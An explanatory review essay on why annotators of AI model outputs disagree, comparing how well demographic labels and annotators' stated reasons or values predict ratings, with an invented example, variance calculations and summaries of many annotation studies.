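# Annotators' Reasons and the Values That Demographic Labels Miss

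## What annotators do, and what their reasons can show

An annotator is a person who rates or labels texts, images or the outputs of an AI model. Companies that build chatbots rely on annotators to train and test language models, which are programs that write by predicting which words are likely to come next. A rating can be a label such as "harmful", a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two replies. Annotators often rate the same reply differently. Researchers can try to explain these differences using demographic labels, which are recorded categories such as age group, gender, ethnicity, education or country. They can also ask annotators for a rationale, which is their stated reason for the rating, normally in free text, and look for the values behind it.

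### How ratings reach a model

Developers ask for human judgement mainly on questions that have no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. An annotator can't look up which poem is better, as they could look up who the president of the United States is.

The main method for training a language model on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators rank several possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developers merge the rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Fourth, they adjust the language model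 to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

Most of what happens to disagreement happens in the middle two steps. The usual reward model follows a formula known as Bradley–Terry. If reply A has the score r_A and reply B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen, and a reply that leads by two points has a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each reply has one score, and the formula does not include who made the choice or why.

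Annotators mainly either compare replies or score each one separately. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of each kind. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair of replies and mark the better one as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between two scores counts as a preference. Some teams collect both kinds of rating. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface where annotators score each reply on set dimensions, including factual grounding and safety, before ranking the replies side by side. A choice between two replies can hide how strongly the annotator felt, and one person's 4 may be another's 3, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement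 Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers commonly reduce rankings to a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply because such data are easy to train on.

Ratings are also used to evaluate finished models, and language models increasingly do the rating in place of people. Zhang and colleagues found that these automatic judges consistently pick a winner even when human annotators are split, which unfairly penalises a model that refuses an unsafe request or asks the user to clarify a vague one. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) instead used rankings to check the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people ranked four replies to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. Comparing the rankings with the Model Spec showed where people disagreed with it, and the explanations helped the researchers work out what change in wording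 people might want.

### Disagreement as noise, and as information

For a long time, researchers usually handled disagreement among annotators by removing it. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace this approach to a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that every item has one true, unobserved label and that every annotator has a characteristic pattern of errors. It estimates the most probable labels and the annotators' error rates together, using only the ratings. If three reliable annotators label a text "toxic" and an unreliable one labels it "not toxic", the researcher learns something about the fourth annotator from that rating but very little about the text.

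Assuming that each item has one correct label is reasonable when the task is to mark the nouns in a sentence, but less so when it is to say whether a joke is offensive. Aroyo and Welty questioned the assumption of a single truth in 2015. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement in 2022, and in 2023 Cabitza and colleagues used "perspectivism" for the practice of modelling different viewpoints instead of merging them. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that developers should preserve variation for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself), whether or not it makes a model more accurate. That is a moral position, which no experiment could establish, but the claim that disagreement carries information is empirical and has decent evidence behind it.

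Much of that evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues. After they set aside cases where all the annotators saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers sorted the causes in samples of these cases into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per case. The length of the replies played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Prompts that allowed two valid readings played a part in 20% and 22%, and outright errors in the replies, which some annotators may have missed or weighed lightly, in 14% and 24%. Reward models that the team trained on the same data favored the preferred reply by about the same margin whether annotators had disagreed or agreed.

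However, the researchers classified the causes themselves, and three of them who sorted the same examples agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Not all disagreement is meaningful, either. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time.

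Whether a disagreement counts as noise depends partly on what the developers want from annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, annotators extend the developers' own judgement to cases that the developers have no time for, so a dissenting rating is an error. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 worked largely this way. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the second role, annotators supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, agreement is a good sign, but if it concerns what a community finds offensive, the aim is to measure the spread of opinion. In the third, annotators have the authority to settle what a system should do, like a small legislature, and nobody should expect them to agree. Instructions seldom make the role clear. InstructGPT's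 annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that they could tell whether to judge this by company policy, their own standards or the community's. He suggests that such vagueness may explain part of the low agreement that researchers report.

Xu and colleagues distinguish error from variation by what produced the rating. An error is a rating given for an invalid reason, such as a slip of the mouse or a misread instruction. If that is right, a score alone is not enough to tell error from variation, because someone who misread the reply and someone who read it carefully and hated it can both give it a 1.

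### Values, preferences, requirements and intentions

Here, a value is something a person holds to matter, such as loyalty or autonomy, that guides their judgement across cases. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a preference as an ordering of two options. They call the concept "thin" because it contains only the idea that one option is better. Values such as honesty, health or beauty are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as praise it. On their account, people build preferences out of values. A person assesses the options under each value that applies, weighs the results against one another as far as they can be weighed, and then decides. They do not claim that anyone does all this for every choice, since habit can take over much of it.

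An annotator's reasons matter most when a new case comes up. Someone who prefers a blunt reply to a gentle one may care about honesty, or may just be short of time. The recorded preference is the same, but only the person who cares about honesty has a reason to want bluntness from a chatbot that is breaking bad news when there is no hurry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that without the reasons behind a preference, a model is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways the person would endorse.

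AI researchers mostly overlook the difference. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They found that 82% of the papers treat preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% start from principles. Most (79%) neither define nor describe values, and many use "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. Yet 90% treat values as measurable.

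The sample behind these figures leans towards preferences, because the team began with four much-cited papers, all closely tied to training on human preferences, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. The 82% therefore describes an influential technical literature, not everything that people have written about AI and values. The coding was also partly a matter of judgement. The coders agreed 85.5% of the time on the question of preferences or principles (kappa 0.467), but only 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines values (kappa 0.221). The 79% is therefore the less reliable figure, though kappa does tend to be low when nearly all the answers fall on one side. The gap between 82% and 9% is wide enough that a good deal of miscoding would not close it.

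People who explain a rating often name something other than a value. One such thing is a requirement, a condition that an output must meet for this annotator in this use. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of requirements at OpenAI. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt, then rated possible criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Another was to include the Islamic context. These requirements conflict, but both could come from respect for the people in question.

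An intention is the purpose that an annotator sees in the request or the output, or wants the rating to serve. It is specific to one case, whereas a value carries over from one case to the next. The two can also diverge. *What are human values* (2024) argues that values may guide a model better than the intent of the person instructing it, who may not know everything important in the situation.

### An invented example: the brother's loan

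In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether he should stop lending money to his brother, and the chatbot advises him to stop. Four annotators, A to D, rate the reply from 1 to 5. A and B share every demographic label on file. Both are women in their thirties with a university degree, from the same country and of the same ethnicity. C and D are both men over sixty who left school early.

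| Annotator | Group | Rating | Rationale | What the rationale names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Women, thirties, degree | 2 | "Family comes first" | A value: loyalty |
| B | Women, thirties, degree | 5 | "He has a right to say no" | A value: autonomy |
| C | Men, over sixty, no degree | 2 | "It should have asked how much is owed" | A requirement: facts before advice |
| D | Men, over sixty, no degree | 5 | "He wanted help refusing and got it" | An intention: the user's purpose |

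The average rating is 3.5 among the women, among the men and overall, so knowing an annotator's group does not help predict their rating. A and B have the same demographic labels, but they disagree because one puts loyalty first and the other puts autonomy first. A reward model trained to minimize squared error on these ratings will predict 3.5, although no annotator gave that rating.

Annotators who give the same rating can have reasons that would lead them to opposite verdicts on a slightly different case. A and C both rated the reply low, but suppose the chatbot first asked how much the brother owes and then gave the same advice. C's complaint would be gone, so his rating should rise, while A's should stay the same because her objection wasn't about the amount. B and D both rated the reply high, but suppose the user said at the outset that he wants to keep lending and needs help planning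 for it. Advice to refuse would then defeat the purpose D was judging by, so his 5 should fall, while B may well still approve of a reply that reminds the man he is free to say no.

A rationale could also expose a plain mistake. If a fifth annotator gave the reply a 1 and wrote that the chatbot should not have told the man to keep lending, a researcher would know to set that rating aside. Without the rationale, the rating would have looked like strong support for A.

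The example was built to make demographic labels useless and reasons decisive, but real data may not be so clear-cut. Three questions remain. The first is how much labels predict about ratings. Xu and Jurgens find that the effect of labels varies from task to task, and Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, treat them as at best proxies for values. The second is what reasons add once a researcher has collected and sorted them, and whether they also explain the ratings of people who didn't supply them. The third is whether the reasons can be trusted, since Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that even the ratings always express an opinion the annotator really holds.

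## How much demographic labels predict about ratings

In the example of the brother's loan, both demographic groups had the same average rating. Real groups often differ on average, but treating that difference as a description of each member is a mistake that researchers call the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson and give an example from ratings of toxic language. White annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

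### A real difference that explains 3% of the variation

A difference between groups can be real and still barely help predict an individual's rating. Suppose 1,000 annotators, split evenly between two demographic groups, rate one reply from 1 to 5. One group averages 3.0 and the other 3.4. Within each group, the variance (the average squared distance from the group's mean) is 1.44.

The overall mean is 3.2, so each group's mean is 0.2 away from it. Squaring that distance gives the variance between the groups, 0.04. Adding the variance within the groups, 1.44, gives a total of 1.48. The share of variance explained is the fraction of the total variance that comes from differences between the group means. Here it is 0.04 / 1.48, or about 3%.

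Suppose the researcher sorts the same ratings by value instead. Half of the annotators put loyalty first and average 2.2, and the other half put autonomy first and average 4.2. The variance within each group is 0.48. Each group's mean is 1.0 from the overall mean of 3.2, so the variance between the groups is 1.00, and the values explain 1.00 / 1.48, or about 68%, of the total variance.

| Grouping | Group means | Variance between groups | Variance inside groups | Share explained |
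|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic label | 3.0 and 3.4 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 3% |
| Value | 2.2 and 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 68% |

Both rows can describe the same people. If 40% of the first demographic group and 60% of the second put autonomy first, the first group's mean is 0.4 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 3.0, and the second's is 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.4. The label is a weak proxy for the value. Guessing a person's value from their group would be wrong 40% of the time, and the two-point gap between the values shrinks to 0.4 points between the groups.

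With 500 annotators in each group, a statistical test would easily detect the 0.4-point difference, which is more than five times its standard error. But knowing a person's group barely improves a guess about their rating. Guessing 3.2 for everybody gives a typical error of about 1.22 points (the square root of the total variance). Knowing the person's demographic group reduces this to 1.20, and knowing their value reduces it to 0.69, assuming the researcher learned the value from something other than the rating. Studies of demographic labels often seem to contradict each other because some test whether a difference exists and others measure how much it explains.

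### Group differences in real ratings

Pei and Jurgens (2023) argue in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* that demographic labels matter a good deal. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. In one part, 262 annotators rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. For the same comment, Black annotators gave ratings about 0.29 points higher than White annotators and about 0.6 points higher than Hispanic annotators. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments about 0.31 points higher than the youngest annotators did. Ratings did not differ measurably between men and women or between people with different levels of education.

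Other labels mattered in the part of the dataset where annotators answered questions about a passage by highlighting the right words. People with graduate degrees did better than people who had only finished high school, and women scored slightly lower than men. Pei and Jurgens could not test the causes, but they point out that the gaps resemble known inequalities in education and economic opportunity.

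These differences may be real without explaining much of the variation in ratings. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets and found that the recorded facts about annotators could explain between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings. The same kind of analysis explained more than 70% of the variation in responses to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The method can therefore detect a strong relationship, but it assumed that each fact has a separate, linear effect, so it would miss effects that depend on a combination of facts.

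The figure is low partly because some comments are far more offensive than others, and no fact about an annotator can explain that variation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in sexism labels, which left 8% for demographics and everything else. Gender and age had no significant effect. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would label a given tweet sexist were 5.5 times the odds for a White annotator.

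The 8% share of variance and the odds ratio of 5.5 are compatible because most tweets are fairly clear cases. If a White annotator has a 1% chance of calling a tweet sexist, multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises the chance to only about 5%. If the chance is 50%, it rises to about 85%. A label that explains little of the variance can still matter a lot for the borderline texts that annotators disagree about.

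Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, raise a more serious problem with the POPQUORN result. Pei and Jurgens's analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being harsher than others. Each annotator rated about 50 comments, so if a few of the people aged 60 to 64 happen to be harsh about everything, the analysis counts each of their ratings as independent evidence about age.

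Maurer and colleagues analysed the same ratings, adjusting for how harshly each annotator rated in general, and found that no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. The same was true of a second dataset, in which 1,385 annotators rated hate speech. Most of the remaining effects came from the wording of the texts. A few came from a combination of annotator and text. For example, older annotators' ratings of offensiveness depended more on how many hateful words a comment contained.

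This means that Pei and Jurgens's tests probably overstate how certain the group differences are. It does not prove that the differences are zero, because Maurer and colleagues chose a method designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, and 262 people is a small sample for estimating the effects of age, race, gender, education and occupation.

### Predicting the ratings of new annotators

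A more demanding test is whether labels help a model predict ratings it has not seen. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 ratings of online comments as toxic or not toxic, given by 5,002 annotators. Their baseline model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34. A third had the same added layers, but the researchers shuffled the annotators among the groups at random to check whether the extra layers alone would improve predictions.

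The scores, which weight toxic and non-toxic ratings equally and have a maximum of 100, were almost identical. For female annotators, the baseline scored 62.2, the version with real groups 62.3 and the version with shuffled groups 62.4. For male annotators, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, respectively. Grouping people by age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the scores either.

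But all three versions had already been trained on each annotator's own ratings, about 22 per person before the researchers set some aside for testing. Once a model has been trained on a particular woman's ratings, her gender may add nothing, even if it would have been a useful first guess. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that labels can serve as first guesses. They would be most useful for people about whom the model has no other information, and this experiment did not include any.

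Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, did include them. They combined five datasets in which annotators rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of conversations with a chatbot, and the sentiment of tweets. The combined data had 21,632 texts, 2,614 annotators and 147,297 annotations. The team trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict how a particular annotator rated a particular text.

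One version of the model received only the text. Another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, and a fourth received all of this information. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random starting points to detect small differences reliably.

They then divided the data in two ways. In one test, the texts were new but the annotators had appeared in training. Here the demographic labels improved predictions a little in all five tasks. The ID numbers improved them much more, and adding labels to the ID numbers brought no substantial further gain. The other test used held-out annotators, people whose ratings the researchers had kept out of training. Here the gain from labels nearly vanished, and the model did about as well with the text alone. (ID numbers could not help in this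 test, since a new number carries no information.)

If the model had learned something about groups, such as that older women tend to rate curt emails as rude, the labels should also have improved its predictions for older women who were not in its training data. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using the labels to identify individual annotators.

Suppose the training data includes only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, and she usually gives low ratings. Given this description and a new text, the model can predict a low rating and will often be right, because the rare combination of labels identifies her. If another woman with the same description is among the held-out annotators, the model will predict similar ratings for her, without good evidence that the two women rate alike.

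To test the name-tag explanation, the researchers compared annotators with a unique combination of labels to annotators with a common one. The labels greatly improved predictions for annotators with unique combinations but brought no consistent improvement for the others, as expected if the explanation is right.

All the annotators were from the United States, so the result provides little evidence about country or culture. The main experiments used a single family of models, though a smaller check with Mistral 7B gave the same pattern. Some of the datasets also had few annotators. The safety data had only 104, and even a perfect learner would struggle to work out from so few people how age, gender, race and education affect ratings. But too little data is probably not the whole explanation, because even in the sentiment data, which came from 1,481 annotators, the labels did not noticeably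 help with held-out annotators.

### Describing an annotator in the prompt

A researcher can also skip the training and ask an already trained language model how, say, a 60-year-old woman with a college degree would rate a text. This is called demographic prompting. Most earlier studies of it tested one or two labels or compared a prompt without labels to a prompt with all of them. Even when the full description failed, a shorter one might have worked. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, therefore tested every combination of the available labels on five tasks with five openly available models.

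Describing annotators with only a few labels sometimes improved agreement between models and human annotators, which the researchers measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. In the toxicity task, the Mistral model's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Four of the five models improved on this task with one to three labels, and giving all eight was never best. But adding race to the prompt in the politeness task reduced the Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. In about half of the 25 pairings of a model with a task, no combination of labels did better than using none.

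Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks at one to three labels. Some of that peak could be luck, since eight labels form 56 different sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 results has an advantage over a single result. There are also exceptions, such as one model that did best with five labels in the sentiment task. The finding that long descriptions reduce agreement is firmer, because in the toxicity task the full set did significantly worse than the best shorter one for most models.

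The study therefore changes the conclusion from "labels in prompts don't help" to "a few labels help some models with some tasks", but it is hard to know in advance which ones. The size of a label's effect on human ratings did not predict how much the label would help a model, as none of the 25 correlations between the two was significant.

The researchers suggest that a label helps when the groups under it respond to the same words in similar ways. In the toxicity data, the words that influenced one racial group's ratings tended to influence the others' in the same direction, and race was among the labels that helped. In the sentiment data, words tended to influence women's and men's ratings in opposite directions, which the researchers say is why gender did not help. But gender alone was the best prompt for Llama in that task. The explanation is also odd because a prompt names only one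 gender at a time. If a model had learned that men and women react in opposite ways, knowing the annotator's gender should be especially useful. A simpler explanation is that the models haven't learned how the groups differ. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and, for two of the tasks, rests on only five labels.

Models may also change their answers because a prompt contains extra detail. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, tested for this with placebo prompts that described an annotator by height, zodiac sign and house number. Using POPQUORN, they report that gender, race and age notably influenced the ratings from demographic prompts, which earlier studies had not found. This shows that the models respond to the labels, but not whether they respond as real members of those groups would.

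*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on subjective annotation which suggests that describing a person in a language model's prompt works better when human judgements are fairly consistent than when opinions diverge widely. Such descriptions may therefore help least when people disagree, which is when they would be most useful.

### Evidence that labels do help

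The strongest results in favour of labels come from models trained to predict individual ratings of toxic comments. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same collection of comments as the 2023 Orlikowski study and reached a different conclusion. Their model's predictions from the text alone were off by an average of 0.88 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding demographic information reduced the error to 0.79, as did adding the annotators' answers to a short survey about their online experiences. Adding both reduced it to 0.69.

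The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether demographic labels improve predictions once a model has learned from a person's own ratings, while Fleisig and colleagues asked whether labels improve predictions made from the text alone. Labels could easily help in the second case but not the first. Fleisig and colleagues also counted political stance and the importance of religion to the annotator as demographic information, and these are closer to values than age or gender is.

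Here too, the model may have used the answers to identify individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, and the researchers divided the data by comment, so the same people could appear in training and testing. No single answer helped much, which is also suspicious. With race as the only information about the annotator, the model's error was 0.88, the same as with the text alone, and with only gender the error was higher.

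However, giving the model an ID number for each distinct set of answers made its predictions worse (0.92). If the model had been using the answers to identify individual annotators, an ID number should have been ideal. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their model was bad at using arbitrary numbers and better at using descriptions in words. Testing it on held-out annotators would help show whether it was identifying individuals.

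Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model containing several small networks, called experts. For each rating, a routing mechanism selects two or three experts, based partly on the annotator's demographics, so that different experts can learn how different groups judge. They compared the model with other systems on five datasets. It had the lowest error for every demographic group on the toxicity data, and it also did well on two other datasets where annotators often disagreed. It did worse on chatbot safety ratings, which had little connection with demographics.

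This is some of the best evidence that group patterns exist and that a suitable model can use them. But the model also learned a separate representation of each annotator, and 92% of annotators in the offensiveness data and 40% in the toxicity data appeared in both training and testing. The improvement could therefore come partly from what the model learned about individuals. Its clearest success was on the toxicity data, where the overlap was smallest, which is some evidence against this explanation.

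Labels can also predict average differences between groups when they predict little about individuals. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Unlike Pei and Jurgens, Ali and colleagues accounted for some participants being generally harsher than others, so the same objection does not apply to these differences.

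They then trained copies of seven models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' feedback was similar. Models trained on women's feedback scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Yet people within each group disagreed widely. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity, and men and women both scored 0.38.

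Training on a group's ratings can move a model towards the group's average view, because much of the individual variation cancels out. The invented gap of 0.4 barely helps to predict one person's rating, but over thousands of ratings it shifts a model consistently in one direction. Developers who recruit mostly from one group could therefore end up with a different model.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it may favour one group's standards. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found in *The Ghost Annotator* that all four language models they tested diverged more from some demographic groups of annotators than from others. Ali and colleagues also compared the trained models mainly on qualities where the groups' ratings had already differed.

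### Why labels fail, and when they still predict

The studies suggest four reasons why a demographic label may predict ratings badly, and each calls for a different remedy.

One explanation is that people in the same group hold different values. This is true in the invented example, even though the group averages really differ. Ratings from a million annotators would give a very precise estimate of the 0.4 difference, but the label would still explain 3% of the variance. To predict ratings better, the researcher would have to measure something else about the annotators. The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups fits this explanation, although some of it may be due to carelessness.

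Alternatively, the categories may be too coarse. Orlikowski and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that being a man may mean different things depending on a person's education, which the label "man" hides. If coarse categories were the main problem, combining labels should help. In the 2025 study, combining four labels did not improve predictions for held-out annotators, and in demographic prompting the longest descriptions were never the best. This is evidence against the explanation, but not conclusive, because age, gender, race and education together still leave out religion, region and much else.

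Combining labels also leaves very few people in each category. Xu, Derricks and colleagues count 177 combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education among the 262 annotators in POPQUORN's offensiveness data, or about 1.5 people per combination. Even the toxicity data, with more than 17,000 annotators, has only about seven per combination. With so few people, a model can hardly separate what a group has in common from what one member thinks, and the labels start to identify individuals. Recruiting more people would solve this, but the number needed grows quickly with every label added.

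The same label can predict harsher ratings for one task or kind of text and more lenient ratings for another. Pei and Jurgens found that Black annotators rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, but the same emails as more polite. Maurer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sap and others in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated African-American English as more toxic. In a dataset with both kinds of text, the two effects could partly cancel out, making political leaning seem to matter less than it does.

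This last explanation also suggests that labels should predict best when the content concerns the group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and others which found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic, and they expected labels to be more useful for texts about particular groups than for the general mix of toxic comments in their own data. Fleisig and colleagues found that demographic and survey information together reduced the average error from 0.89 to 0.73 for annotators who belonged to the group a comment targeted. They argue that these annotators deserve particular attention anyway, because they are the people a hateful comment would harm and they often know the most about that harm.

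Gender predicts ratings in some studies but not in others. Pei and Jurgens found no measurable difference between men and women rating general Reddit comments, while Ali and colleagues did find one for replies to prompts about gender. In the 2025 study that attributed 92% of the variance to the tweets, men and women did not differ significantly in whether they labelled tweets as sexist, but ethnicity mattered. Researchers should therefore check whether a group's members rate texts differently before relying on the demographic label, even when the texts are about that group.

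## Ways of asking annotators for their reasons

Demographic labels leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained, so some researchers ask annotators for their reasons. How much they learn depends on how they ask. In the invented example of the brother's loan, annotator A gave a 2 to the chatbot's advice to stop lending because she puts loyalty first. The table shows what a researcher might record after asking her in each of six ways.

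| Form of question | What A might give |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | She marks "stop lending him money" |
| Tick-box | "The reply conflicts with my values" |
| Optional comment | "Family comes first", or nothing |
| Required explanation | "Family comes first. You don't drop your brother over money." |
| Ranked values | 1. Loyalty; 2. Generosity |
| Interview | To her, loyalty means staying close to a relative in trouble, with or without a loan |

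The forms lower in the table take more of A's time, but they can change what the researcher expects her to do next. Only the interview suggests that she might accept a reply telling the man to keep his money and visit his brother more often.

### Highlighted words

With highlighting, an annotator chooses a label and marks the words in the text that justify it. This probably adds little time, and researchers can easily compare the results because each one is a set of words. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their decisions.

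Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used the highlights to check whether annotators who disagreed had simply misread the post. They looked at posts that some annotators labelled "hate speech", others labelled "offensive" and nobody labelled "normal", which made up 43% of the disputed posts in the test set. For each pair of annotators, the researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. If one person marks four words and the other marks only three of those, the similarity is 0.75.

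The highlights of annotators who chose different labels had an average similarity of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for annotators who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.77). A visible cluster of pairs highlighted exactly the same words but still chose different labels. A researcher who saw only the highlights could therefore tell little about whether two annotators agreed. Highlights show which words annotators focused on but not what standard they applied. For example, one person may treat any slur as hate speech, while another reserves the term for threats.

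Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the annotators probably had different thresholds for hate speech, because careless readers would not highlight the same words so often. This is plausible, but even a hurried reader will mark the only slur in a short post. Highlights also can't show whether someone clicked the wrong label. The researchers acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate different thresholds from noise.

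A bigger problem for chatbot replies is that annotators can't highlight what a reply leaves out. Annotator C gave the reply a 2 because it didn't ask how much the brother owed. He would have to leave the text unmarked or mark words he didn't particularly object to.

### Tick-boxes and sliders

A list of ready-made reasons can include omissions, and annotators can complete it in a few clicks. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used sliders instead of tick-boxes so that people could also show how much each reason mattered. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A participant typed a prompt, saw up to four replies, rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

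After the conversation, participants rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written" from "Very unimportant" to "Very important", or marked them as not applicable. Other statements concerned factual accuracy, safety, creativity and the participant's values. The session, including an opening survey, took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £10.50 per person at £9 an hour.

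The sliders may not have isolated people's reasons very well. Participants also rated how well their chosen model had done on each quality, and for every quality except safety, these ratings correlated strongly with the reasons they gave for choosing it. Someone who thought a reply was well written tended to give that as a reason for choosing it, which may be true, but she may also have been praising the reply a second time. The reasons correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the opening survey. Most reasons were also rated near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell a decisive reason from a minor one.

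Ready-made reasons can also be too vague. A participant who drags the values slider to "Very important" shows that values mattered to her, but not which ones. The criteria in OpenAI's CoVal project are more specific, such as leaving out religious commentary, but specific criteria have to fit the prompt, so somebody must write new ones for each prompt. A list may also suggest reasons that a participant had not thought of.

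### Comments and required explanations

A text box lets annotators give reasons the researchers did not anticipate. An optional box adds little work, but people can leave it empty, as some annotators did when rating the safety of images. Researchers can't assume that these annotators had the same reasons as the ones who wrote something.

What people write also depends on the question. At the end of each PRISM conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked for open feedback, and participants wrote 29 words on average. They asked participants what an ideal interaction would look like, what was good, bad or missing, and what they would change, but not why they had preferred one reply to another. Since the feedback covers the whole conversation, comments are also hard to connect to particular choices.

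Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used this feedback to estimate how often people prefer a reply because of their values. They sampled 200 participants and kept only conversations about something controversial or something important to the participant. GPT-5.4, a language model, then marked which of seven reasons each piece of feedback mentioned. Of the 775 pieces of feedback, 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% good writing. Only 11.4%, or about 88, explicitly gave agreement with the participant's values as a reason.

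Yao and colleagues conclude that the general quality of the replies mostly determined people's preferences, even in these conversations, and that a preference is therefore poor evidence of a value. The second claim is safer than the first, because the 11.4% counts people who brought up their values when asked about an ideal conversation. More might have done so if someone had asked why they chose the reply. GPT-5.4 also had to put praise for a reply that presented several viewpoints under "diversity", although the person giving the praise may have cared about fairness.

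Yao and colleagues sorted the pairs of replies into four groups by how much their values differed. If values often drove people's choices, their feedback should have mentioned values more often as the difference grew. The share of feedback that mentioned values was 5.7% for the most similar pairs, 15.5% and 13.9% for the two middle groups, and 10.4% for the most different. The share did not rise steadily, but even the most different replies in PRISM may have expressed fairly similar values.

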